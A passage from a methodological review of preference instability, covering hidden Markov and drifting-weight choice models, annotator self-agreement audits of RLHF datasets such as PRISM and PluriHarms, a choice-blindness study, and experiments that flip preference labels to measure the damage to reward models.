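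Each choice of B therefore multiplies the odds that the person is using the years-only rule by about 3.7. If an observer starts by giving that rule a 5% chance and allows for a possible switch before each new question, the probability rises to 16% after one B, 47% after two, 77% after three and 91% after four. A change of rule explains a run of Bs better than repeated slips do, although a single B could easily be a slip.

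In practice, the analyst must also estimate the weights and the probabilities of switching. A computer starts with guesses for both and uses all the answers, earlier and later, to calculate how likely the person was to be in each state at each question. It then updates the switching probabilities and refits each state's weights, counting each answer in proportion to the probability that the person was in that state when giving it. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle. Different starting guesses can lead to different solutions, so analysts usually try many.

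#### Choosing the number of states

Adding a state never worsens a model's best possible fit to the answers used for fitting, even if the person has only one rule. With eight features, a single logistic rule has eight parameters, a two-state model has 19 and a three-state model has 32. To check whether the extra states help, analysts hold out some sessions and calculate the probability that each model gives to the answers in them. They hold out whole sessions because removing scattered answers would leave gaps in the sequence.

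A real improvement may be hard to see in any single prediction. Suppose a one-state model gives the recorded answers a typical probability of 0.70, and a two-state model raises this to 0.73. Over 60 held-out answers, the two-state model makes the whole sequence about 12 times as probable. It might still predict no more of those answers correctly, because it may mostly change how confident the predictions are.

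The largest possible gain in accuracy depends on the person. In the earlier example of two error-free rules, a single model could be right at most 87.5% of the time, but a hidden Markov model could approach 100% if each rule lasted long enough for the model to detect it.

Neuroscientists who fitted these models to simple perceptual decisions by mice and people found states that lasted for tens to hundreds of trials. Participants in the kidney study answered only 60 questions per session, so a state that lasted as long might not change within a session.

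#### Engaged and lapsed states in people

Recent work on human behaviour often looks for lapses of engagement. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) describes a person as either "engaged", meaning they learn from rewards and use what they have learned, or "lapsed", meaning they guess. The model uses response times as well as choices. It assumes that a person gradually accumulates noisy evidence until there is enough for one option. In the lapsed state, the evidence favours neither option on average, so each has a 50% chance of being chosen.

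*Shared hidden-factor information framework for multiple behavioral tasks* (2026) extends this approach to people who complete several tasks and allows measured characteristics or circumstances to affect the probability of switching. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) applies a hidden Markov model to an earlier experiment on decisions under time pressure. In the model's "controlled" state, people can answer more accurately by taking longer.

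A second state in a fitted model may reflect a second way of choosing, or only a lapse, which is a period of noisy responses that provides no new information about what the person values. To tell which is more likely, the analyst has to look at the weights in that state. If they are all close to zero, the person was probably guessing. If some are large and the trade-offs differ from those in the other state, a change of rule is more plausible.

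### Weights that drift from one choice to the next

People may also change too gradually for a model with a few distinct states. Roy, Bak and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting the dynamics of behavior in sensory decision-making experiments*, present PsyTrack, a program that estimates a separate set of logistic weights for every choice. After each trial, every weight moves by a small random amount:

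weight on the next trial = weight on this trial + random step.

The steps come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Each weight has its own typical step size, σ. A weight stays fixed if its σ is zero, and if every σ is zero, the model reduces to ordinary logistic regression.

PsyTrack infers thousands of weights from one yes-or-no answer per trial, which is possible only because the model assumes that each weight has similar values on neighbouring trials. It first finds the step sizes that make the recorded choices most probable, averaging over all the paths the weights could have taken. It then finds the most probable path given those step sizes.

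Roy and colleagues tested PsyTrack on a simulated participant whose four weights drifted over 5,000 trials, and recovered both the weights and their step sizes. In a second simulation, they divided 5,000 trials into sessions of 500. One weight drifted continuously, one changed only between sessions and one did both. They gave PsyTrack a separate step size for the gaps between sessions, and it identified how each weight changed.

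When a simulated weight changed suddenly within a session, PsyTrack estimated a smooth slope. A gradual curve in its output may therefore reflect one abrupt change. Hidden Markov models, by contrast, can represent a steady drift only as a series of steps.

Roy and colleagues also applied the method to mice, rats and people learning perceptual tasks. In one task, previous trials influenced rats' choices early in training but did not influence people's. The weights on such irrelevant information can shrink with training, so this kind of drift may simply be learning.

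The kidney data contain far fewer answers than these simulations. In the earlier rough calculation, with five features and 60 answers per session, random error that flips 10% of the answers scatters the fitted weights by about 12 degrees in any one direction, and the difference between two sessions by about 16 degrees. An 18-degree turn in the person's weights would change a tenth of their answers, yet it is hardly larger than the scatter between two sessions. Fitting a steady trend through all five sessions would reduce the uncertainty only to about 15 degrees.

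Statistical theory also shows that tracking change takes more data. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Bong, Li and colleagues, 2020) estimates how the strengths of sports teams vary over time. For each date, the method fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the match results, giving more weight to matches played close to that date. Halving the error takes about four times as many matches if the strengths are constant and the schedule is balanced, but about eight times as many if the strengths change.

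This is partly because a wide window includes outdated matches, while a narrow one contains too few. Matches from both sides of a date work well for describing the past, but someone predicting the next choice has only the earlier ones. Training that gives more weight to recent answers involves the same choice of window.

### Switches between known strategies

If researchers already know which decision rules people are likely to use, they can test for those rules directly. Lee and Gluck (2021), in *Modeling Strategy Switches in Multi-attribute Decision Making*, infer when someone switched, which strategies they used and how likely each strategy was to follow another. Their Bayesian method uses a spike-and-slab prior, which sets aside some probability for no switch and spreads the rest over possible switches. It also estimates individual and group switching tendencies jointly, so the group's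 data inform the estimates for individuals with little data of their own.

Lee and Gluck applied it to five earlier data sets. In the example provided with their code, *Switching Strategies*, 38 people each made 120 choices between two options described by four yes-or-no cues. The candidate strategies are as follows:

- Take-the-best checks the cues from most to least reliable, and decides by the first one that differs.
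- Tallying counts the cues in each option's favour.
- The weighted additive strategy gives more reliable cues more weight and adds them up.
- Guessing ignores the cues.

The code considers up to five switches per person, but many choices cannot distinguish the strategies. Four yes-or-no cues allow 16 options, which make 120 pairs. With the cue weights in the example data, take-the-best and the weighted additive strategy predict opposite choices on only nine of these pairs. In all nine, the most reliable cue that differs between the options favours one, and two or three less reliable cues favour the other. If someone saw every pair once in random order and switched strategies halfway through, only four or five answers after the switch would distinguish these two strategies.

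Tallying and the weighted additive strategy never predict opposite choices on the 120 pairs. In 27 pairs, however, each option has the same number of cues in its favour, so a person who tallies has to guess while one who weighs the cues does not. The two strategies can therefore be separated only by how consistently the person answers on these tied pairs. A person who weighs the cues but makes many slips on them could look like one who tallies.

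#### Switching in a gambling task

In *Strategy Switching in Sequential Decision Tasks*, Hu, Shen and Dai (2023) looked for strategy switching in the Iowa Gambling Task, where people repeatedly draw from four decks of cards and learn from the wins and losses. Two decks pay more on each draw but lose money in the long run. One strategy is to learn the value of each deck gradually from experience. A simpler one is to stay with a deck after a win and tend to leave it after a loss.

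In data on 617 healthy people from ten studies, a model that allowed a switch between learning and a simpler strategy fitted about half of them better than any of three single-strategy models. Hu and colleagues then assigned 160 new participants to make 100 draws and 161 to make 200. The switching model was the best fit for a larger share of the group that made 200.

Hu and colleagues interpret this as more switching in longer tasks. They may be right, since people have more time to get tired or try something new. But a longer record also makes any switch easier to detect, so the share of people who appear to switch could rise even if the same number had switched by the hundredth draw. Analysing only the first 100 draws from the longer task would help separate these explanations. The switching model was also compared with only three alternatives, so some people who appeared to switch may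 have used a single strategy that none of those models described.

### How repeatable are fitted parameters?

Another common approach is to fit a model to many people in two sessions and correlate each parameter across the sessions. A low correlation can seem to show that people changed, but estimation error lowers it as well. If nobody's true parameter changes, the expected correlation is

variation between people / (variation between people + variance of estimation error).

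In the rough calculation for kidney choices, 60 answers per session leave an error variance of 1/60 in each estimated weight. If the variance of true weights across people is also 1/60, the estimates from two sessions will have a correlation of about 0.5, even though no one's true weights have changed. With 240 answers per session, the correlation would be about 0.8.

In 2012, Glöckner and Pachur fitted cumulative prospect theory to each person's choices in two sessions a week apart. The theory models choice under risk, with parameters for attitudes to gains, losses and probabilities. All the parameters were correlated across the sessions, and the correlations were stronger in a simple version of the model. The theory also predicted people's choices better with individual parameters than with one fixed set for everyone. The estimates therefore contained some lasting information about individuals,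 though they were not perfectly repeatable.

Parameter estimates can also be unreliable because two parameters affect choices in nearly the same way. Many reinforcement-learning models have a learning rate, which determines how far each outcome moves an option's estimated value, and a sensitivity, which determines how strongly those values affect choices. Suppose estimated values start at zero and an option pays a reward of 1. A learner with a rate of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 10 and a learner with a rate of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 2 would then both favour that option over an untried one by log-odds of 1.0. After a second reward of 1, the first learner would choose it 87% of the time and the second 82%.

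Researchers may need to observe many choices to distinguish two such learners. A person who hasn't changed could therefore get a learning rate of 0.1 in one session and 0.5 in the next, and the two fitted models might still make similar predictions. Comparing predictions, as the kidney studies did with models from different sessions, is less vulnerable to this problem than comparing parameters.

To estimate the effect of random error, the analyst can simulate two sessions from each person's fitted parameters and refit the model to both. If the parameter estimates correlate clearly less across the real sessions than across the simulated ones, the gap needs another explanation, such as a real change between sessions or a model that describes people badly. Hu and colleagues warn that fitting one strategy to people who switch strategies can bias the parameter estimates, and so produce misleading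 differences between patients and healthy people.

### When a steady person appears to switch

A model of the wrong form can make a fixed rule appear to change. The person in the earlier case cares whether a patient has any dependents but not how many. If the first half of a survey mostly compares patients who have no dependents with patients who have one, and the second half mostly compares patients who have one with patients who have two, a hidden Markov model with linear rules may fit two states, and PsyTrack may show a decline in the weight on dependents.

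Putting the questions in random order makes this less likely. Adaptive questioning makes it more likely, because the kind of question a person sees changes as the model is updated with their answers. Allowing for cut-offs and interactions before looking for changes over time also helps.

Fitting a second kind of model can show whether the states depend on the form of rule the first model assumed. *Diurnal rhythms of choice* fitted two models to rats' choices, one based on logistic-style rules and the other on the accumulation of evidence. The two identified similar states in every animal and predicted choices about equally well. But both were hidden Markov models, which assume distinct states, so their agreement is only weak evidence that distinct states were the right description.

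A stricter check is to simulate people who never switch rules, using the best single rule and a realistic error rate, and run the whole analysis on their answers. If the analysis often finds two states or a drifting weight in these simulated answers, a similar result from real people is weak evidence that their decision rule changed. Simulating people who do switch shows how often the analysis would miss a real change, which is especially useful for short sequences.

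The methods differ in the data they need and the changes they can detect.

| Method | Data needed | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-and-error model | The same questions at least twice per session, in two or more sessions | True preferences that change between sessions | Counts changes within a session as error |
| Scale test | Two sets of choices described by the same features | Changed trade-offs, separately from changed consistency | Misses changes within each set |
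| Hidden Markov model | A long ordered sequence, with rules that each last for several questions | Switches between states, including returns and lapses | May split a steady non-linear rule into states |
| Drifting-weight model (PsyTrack) | A long ordered sequence, with session boundaries marked | Gradual change, and jumps between sessions | Blurs sudden changes within a session |
| Strategy-switch model | An ordered sequence with enough questions on which the strategies differ | When a person moved from one listed strategy to another | Cannot identify a strategy missing from the list |
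| Retest of fitted parameters | Two sessions from many people | Whether differences between people persist | Estimation error can look like change |

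## Audits of human preference data collected for language models

Most preference datasets contain only one answer from each annotator to each comparison, so researchers can't use them to measure how often annotators would contradict themselves. Researchers have therefore run small retests, or searched existing datasets for near-identical questions that the same person answered.

### How often annotators agree with themselves

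Retests are rare in research on language data. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on computational linguistics and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. More than half of those were about machine translation.

The team then had 16 crowdworkers in the United States label the same 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. Each of the four tasks, such as deciding whether a message was offensive, had 50 texts. On average, the annotators repeated 74.2% of their labels. An earlier study of hate speech, also led by Abercrombie, found 74.5%. Previous annotators had disagreed on all 200 texts, so people would probably repeat more of their labels on ordinary texts.

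The instability came mainly from particular texts rather than particular annotators. Individual annotators repeated between 67.5% and 81.5% of their labels. After subtracting the variation expected from chance, the standard deviation was about 3 points between annotators and about 12 points between texts, so removing a few unreliable annotators would have made little difference.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that self-agreement would also help explain why annotators disagree with each other. A question may be a matter of opinion if annotators disagree but each gives the same answer when asked again, and it may be ambiguous or too hard if they also change their own answers. To test this, two researchers labelled each text as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed, and the labels they settled on did not explain the agreement rates.

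The same paper cites two studies that varied the time between answers. When annotators matched words in a sentence to words in its translation, their self-agreement fell steadily as the gap grew from one week to a month. When they rated texts on a scale, they became less consistent as the gap grew from minutes to days. Memory of recent answers could explain part of these declines.

Labels can change systematically rather than through random slips. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the function of each, then repeated the task months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The two sets of labels followed similar sequences of functions, offset by one step. Random slips would be unlikely to produce that pattern, though the evidence comes from a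 single reader.

### A retest of personalised AI responses

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a retest of the kind of comparison that developers use to train language models. Participants compared two responses to a question they had previously asked ChatGPT, one that drew on personal information about them and one that did not. They could rate either response as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers.

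They preferred the same response both times in 51 of the 75 pairs (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had first called it slightly better.

The table applies the ceiling bounds from the section on theory to both retests, with the looser upper bound for tasks with three labels.

| Judgment | Self-agreement | Accuracy ceiling | Study |
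|---|---|---|---|
| Is the message offensive? | 74.4% | 74–85% | Abercrombie and colleagues |
| Is the text positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 69–83% | Abercrombie and colleagues |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another, or neither? | 72.6% | 73–85% | Abercrombie and colleagues |
| Does a phrase refer to something? | 80.5% | 81–89% | Abercrombie and colleagues |
| Which AI response is better? (all 75 pairs) | 68.0% | 68–80% | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* |
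| The same, first answer "much better" | 73.9% | 74–85% | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* |
| The same, first answer "slightly better" | 58.6% | 59–71% | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* |

The bounds for AI responses may be too low, because they are calculated as if every disagreement were a reversal. All 75 first answers expressed a preference, but participants could answer "about the same" on the retest, and the researchers counted that as a disagreement. Ties made up 18% of judgments in the study's main dataset. If they were equally common on the retest, more than half of the 24 disagreements would be ties. Participants would then have preferred the same response in about 83% of the pairs where they expressed a preference both times, and the ceiling for predicting which response they preferred would be between 83% and 91%.

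The sample is also very small. Even if all 75 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate would run from about 57% to 78%, and it should be wider because the answers came from only ten people. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance. However, the kidney studies also found that close calls were less stable.

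Because agreement on slight preferences was low, the researchers tested their reward model only on pairs where the participant had called one response much better. It predicted 72.8% of those choices correctly, close to the self-agreement rate of 73.9%. But a model that always predicted a person's usual answer could reach 85%, or more if some of the disagreements were ties. The researchers had also picked pairs in which personal information substantially changed the response, and people may be less consistent when the two responses are more alike.

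### Searching existing datasets for repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people talked to language models and scored the models' responses from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100 according to how harmful a helpful AI response would be.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that measures how similar texts are in meaning to find cases where one person had rated two items with similar prompts. They counted the two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

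These percentages count inconsistent pairs of scores, not reversed preferences. Someone who scores a response at 90 and later at 70 has given an inconsistent pair, but would still prefer that response both times to one they score at 40.

The share of pairs above the threshold also depends on how the threshold was chosen. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points partly because it is about one standard deviation of the differences between paired ratings. If those differences were normally distributed around zero, about a third would exceed one standard deviation, however small that standard deviation was. The size of the standard deviation is therefore more informative than the share of pairs above it. In a wider pool of PluriHarms pairs, however, 15% of differences were at least twice the annotator's own standard deviation, compared with the 5% expected from a normal distribution.

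#### Different responses to the same prompt

Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. When the responses differed, the annotator may simply have liked one better.

The same problem probably explains a much higher figure in the paper's appendix, where the median PRISM annotator is inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs. The figure is higher mainly because it comes from a different pool of pairs. At the same similarity threshold, the main analysis has 683 pairs and the appendix has 43,933, of which 54.9% are inconsistent even without giving every annotator equal weight. PRISM participants scored up to four models' responses to each opening message, so matching on prompts alone would produce tens of thousands of pairs of different responses. If the larger pool arose this way, a rate above 50% mostly reflects people finding some responses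 better than others.

#### Prompts that were meant to differ

PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the analysis relies on seven pairs of similar prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be equivalent. In the other four, they expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful, for instance because it asked for a more graphic description of animal abuse. The 35.7% inconsistency rate includes all seven pairs. At least 106 of the 240 inconsistencies came from annotators who gave the higher rating to the prompt the researchers also considered more harmful.

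The three equivalent pairs provide better evidence. Ratings within a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words.

Even these pairs may not be equivalent. To create the dataset, Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. Some near-duplicates may therefore have been written to differ in harmfulness. The two reactor prompts had average ratings of 80 and 65, a gap too large for random error to explain easily. Either the wording influenced many people in the same direction, or they saw a real difference between the requests. Only one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

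Ghafouri and colleagues also gave 15 new participants two pairs of equivalent prompts. The average ratings within a pair differed by 17.7 points, but only two participants (about 13%) changed any rating by 15 points or more. These results are hard to reconcile, because such a large average shift would normally require more people to change their ratings that much.

### Classifying the exact repeats

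In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the same annotator gave different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four classes. Two come from the work of Converse and Slovic described earlier: non-attitudes, which have no real opinion behind them, and constructed preferences, which depend on what people happen to notice while answering. The third class is measurement artifacts, which come from problems with the task, such as misreading it. The fourth is genuine preferences that are not yet settled.

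| Class | Cases | Example | Scores from one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A response that only repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A response agreeing with a political statement | 63 and 85 |

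The researchers selected these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 57% in the first class is not an estimate of the share of non-attitudes in preference data as a whole. They acknowledge that the sample can't show how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified the cases partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They take this strong link between content and class as support for their classes, but they had considered the type of content when assigning them. They also accept that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

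Some of the 44 cases may not be retests. After the opening message, PRISM showed participants two responses from the same model at each turn. One repeated response is a reply to the user's thanks that mentions tips on investing money. A model is unlikely to have written that reply word for word in two separate conversations. If both copies were on the screen together, the participant may have scored them differently just to pick one.

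Even a proper retest would rarely identify an individual non-attitude. Suppose annotators have no preference on 20% of comparisons and choose at random, while on the rest they give their usual answer 90% of the time. Random choices would produce reversals on 10% of all comparisons, and departures from the usual answer would produce reversals on another 14.4%. Most reversals would therefore come from comparisons on which the annotator did have a preference, and half of the non-attitudes would look consistent.

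### Consistency and strictness in harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined whether inconsistent annotators change the final labels in a dataset. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of their ratings of the same size

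They interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign that the person's preferences are weak or absent. But the prompts within a theme can range from harmless to very harmful, so someone who distinguishes carefully between them may have a high ratio. Someone who rates every prompt about child harm at 100 has a ratio of zero. The ratio does not measure whether either person would give the same ratings again.

Annotators with ratios below the median gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between a person's ratio and their average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive, so inconsistency is not neutral noise.

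The scale's upper limit may produce part of this link. Suppose one person rates five prompts in a theme at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. A stricter person would add 30 points to each, but the scale stops at 100, so their ratings are 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. The variance falls from 200 to 64, although the two people may be equally consistent. Dividing by the variance of a random set only partly corrects for this, because a random set also includes milder prompts, whose ratings fall well below the limit.

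To see how consistency affects majority labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and used a rating of 50 as the cut-off for harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The researchers report in the main text that removing inconsistent annotators flips 18.6% of labels, but this figure appears to be the sum of the two counts (28 of 150).

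Splitting the annotators at random would also change some labels, especially for prompts with ratings near the cutoff of 50. A group that rates prompts 13 points higher will put more of them above the cutoff, whether or not its judgments are more valid. To isolate the effect of consistency, researchers would need to compare groups with the same average rating. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency would improve a reward model.

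### Replies to objections

One objection to the audit is that annotators may have been inattentive. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining annotators rated clear cases sensibly. People can pass a check and lose concentration later, but the three equivalent pairs offer some support for the reply. One pair asked harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Its typical rating was 6, and a careless rating will usually be far from that, so lapses should be easy to see. Only 5% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart on that pair, compared with 24% on the reactor pair and 22% on a pair about finding weaknesses in software. Lapses alone are therefore unlikely to explain most of the large gaps on the other two pairs.

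Ghafouri and colleagues also respond to the objection that reward models already allow for noise. They argue that combining many ratings can cancel out random errors, but not wording effects that influence many people in the same direction. They agree that future noise models could include such effects.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why language models trained on human feedback work well if the data are so unreliable, but they have no evidence that would decide between these explanations. The problems may not matter in ordinary use, or models may learn the right patterns despite them. The human evaluations used to judge the models may also have the same problems as the training data.

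Repeating questions costs money. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, five annotators each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents per rating, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. With 20 repeats, if an annotator's true rate of agreement with their own earlier answers is 80%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. That is enough to find very erratic annotators but not to rank the others. The 100 repeats per annotator in the example would reduce the error to 4 points.

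### When annotators don't notice a swapped choice

In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly replace what a person chose with an alternative and see whether the person notices. Wu (2026) applied this method to preference data in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, a new page showed a single response, presented it as the one the participant had selected, and asked them to explain why. On four of these pages, the response shown was the one they had rejected.

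Participants did not point out 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people pointed out none of their four. Wu argues that preferences depend heavily on how researchers ask for them, and uses the result to motivate a separate experiment on reward models trained with reversed labels.

But missing a swap does not show that the original choice was random. Participants had compared both responses side by side before the swap, and the program had already recorded their choice. On the next page, they saw only one response, with no label saying whether it had been on the left or the right. To report the swap, they had to remember the text they had chosen and be willing to contradict the website. Someone who would choose the same response 95% of the time could easily fail to do one or the other.

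The explanations also suggest that participants remembered some of their choices. In 34.5% of the swaps, the explanation matched the response the participant had originally chosen, even though the page showed the other response and the participant did not report a problem. One participant praised details about Columbus that appeared only in the original choice. In 21% of the swaps, the explanation matched the replacement, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either.

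Wu also points out that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. But different people gave those labels, so the low agreement could reflect lasting differences of opinion. No one in the experiment judged the same pair twice, and Wu lists test-retest stability as a question for future work. A retest should include pairs that were never part of a swap, because earlier experiments with faces and political attitudes found that misreporting people's choices to them can change what they choose later.

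## Label-flipping experiments: what wrong preferences do to reward models

An audit can estimate how many labels in a preference dataset are unreliable, but not how much they harm a reward model trained on them. To measure that, researchers flip the labels on a chosen share of the comparisons, train a model on the result, and test it on comparisons whose labels they didn't flip. They repeat this at several flip rates to see how the harm grows.

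### The first experiments

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, labeled every comparison using scores from a reward model with 11 billion parameters. They treated these scores as the truth, so every label was correct by definition until they added errors. A smaller language model wrote the responses, which were either summaries of Reddit posts or replies from an AI assistant. The researchers then reversed some of the labels and used DPO to train the smaller model on the resulting data. They measured its win rate, the share of test prompts on which the reward model scored its new output higher than its output from before the training.

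When less than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped with 45% of labels flipped, but it made the model worse when the labels were completely random.

The averaging method from the theory section suggests why the losses start slowly and then speed up. At a flip rate of e, the method needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to reach the same precision. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, about 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. A large dataset may have enough extra labels to make up for a flip rate of 10% or 30%, but is unlikely to have enough for 45%.

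In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) ran a similar test on reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, using four public datasets. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy. One of the datasets was HH-RLHF, in which annotators for the AI company Anthropic chose the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. Training on a tenth to a quarter of its comparisons was enough to reach 95% of the accuracy from training on all of them, so losing five-sixths of the effective data to flips should reduce accuracy only slightly.

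However, reporting accuracy as a percentage of its peak makes the loss look small, because even a coin toss is right half the time. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, guessing by coin toss would reach 71% of that peak. A model that keeps 90% of its peak accuracy is right 63% of the time, so it has lost 7 of the 20 percentage points by which it beat chance.

Shen and colleagues also found that flipping labels made the models less confident. The predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, which in a Bradley-Terry model means that the scores of the two responses moved closer together. On one dataset, the model had been overconfident, so this reduced the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies from 0.183 to 0.086.

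### Accuracy and reward margin

Wu trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF and measured their accuracy and the distance between their scores. Wu flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels at random, then tested the models on 8,552 other comparisons with their original labels. At each flip rate, Wu trained DeBERTa, a text-classification model with 86 million parameters, five times and Gemma-2-2B, a text generator with 2 billion, three times, using different random seeds.

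The reward margin is the score of the response the annotator preferred minus the score of the other one. Wu estimated that the average margin fell to half its original size at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. These estimates come from a curve fitted to the five flip rates, and the Gemma estimate lies between 30% and 50%, where Wu had no measurements. Halving in this range is not surprising, because the shrinkage calculation in the theory section implies that a perfectly fitted model's margins would halve at 25% flips for close calls and at 19% for pairs on which the annotator has a 90% preference.

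DeBERTa's accuracy fell much less. It dropped 0.9 points at a flip rate of 10%, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. It fell to chance only at 50%, a loss of 17.4 points.

Accuracy can hold up while margins shrink because it depends only on which response scores higher. Smaller weights in a choice model can likewise leave its predictions unchanged. Random scatter in the fitted scores will mainly reorder responses whose scores were already close.

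A model's choices can also change more than its accuracy does. At a flip rate of 10%, DeBERTa chose differently from the clean model on 11% of the test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs.

As the labels became less informative, the models relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at 30% flips. At 50%, where the training labels contained no information about quality, the rank correlation was 0.39. A reward model trained on noise may therefore favour long answers rather than score responses at random.

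Wu could detect flips in even 10% of the labels by comparing several models with clean ones. A developer who has only the flawed dataset has no clean model to compare against.

### Whether smaller margins matter in use

If flips shrank every margin by the same factor, they would not affect best-of-n selection, in which a system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Wu tested best-of-n selection by generating 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. For each prompt, each reward model selected the response it scored highest among the first one, two, four and so on up to all 64. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected responses.

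Selection with clean labels raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose and vanished at 50%, so the flips must have changed the order of responses as well as moving their scores closer together.

Every reward model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, including the one trained with 50% of its labels flipped. This is true of any scorer, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. A developer who tracked only those scores would therefore see steady improvement even where the picks had not improved.

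Margins matter more directly in reinforcement learning. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the language model tends to produce. If all the scores have shrunk by the same factor, multiplying them by a constant would reverse this, but it would not correct a wrong ranking.

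### Larger models and an outside judge

Wu's judge was itself a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, which may give the models with the fewest flips an advantage. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 as an outside judge. Each reward model picked the response it scored highest out of 20, and GPT-5 compared that pick with the language model's default response. The table gives the share of comparisons the pick won, for reward models trained in the standard way.

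| Model and task | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |

Raising the share of flipped labels from 0 to 20% lowered scores by 2 to 8 points, and raising it from 20% to 40% lowered them by another 7 to 13. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern of slow and then faster losses. In the third row, flipping 40% of the labels made the picks worse than the default response. DPO-trained models lost 16 to 19 points with 40% of the labels flipped.

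Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, on labels that recorded how much better one response was. They replaced some labels with random ones rather than reversing them. Fewer than half of the replacements reverse a preference, since the rest fall on the correct side or on a tie. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced, and to 75.7% with half replaced. With half replaced, accuracy fell by only 2 points on safety questions but by 19 on reasoning questions. Moving every label one step up or down the scale made almost no difference to the overall result, probably because such a small move seldom changes which response is labelled better.

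Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, also found that a standard Bradley-Terry reward model's accuracy on RewardBench declined steadily when they flipped 10% to 20% of the labels. When they flipped 50%, accuracy fell to chance.

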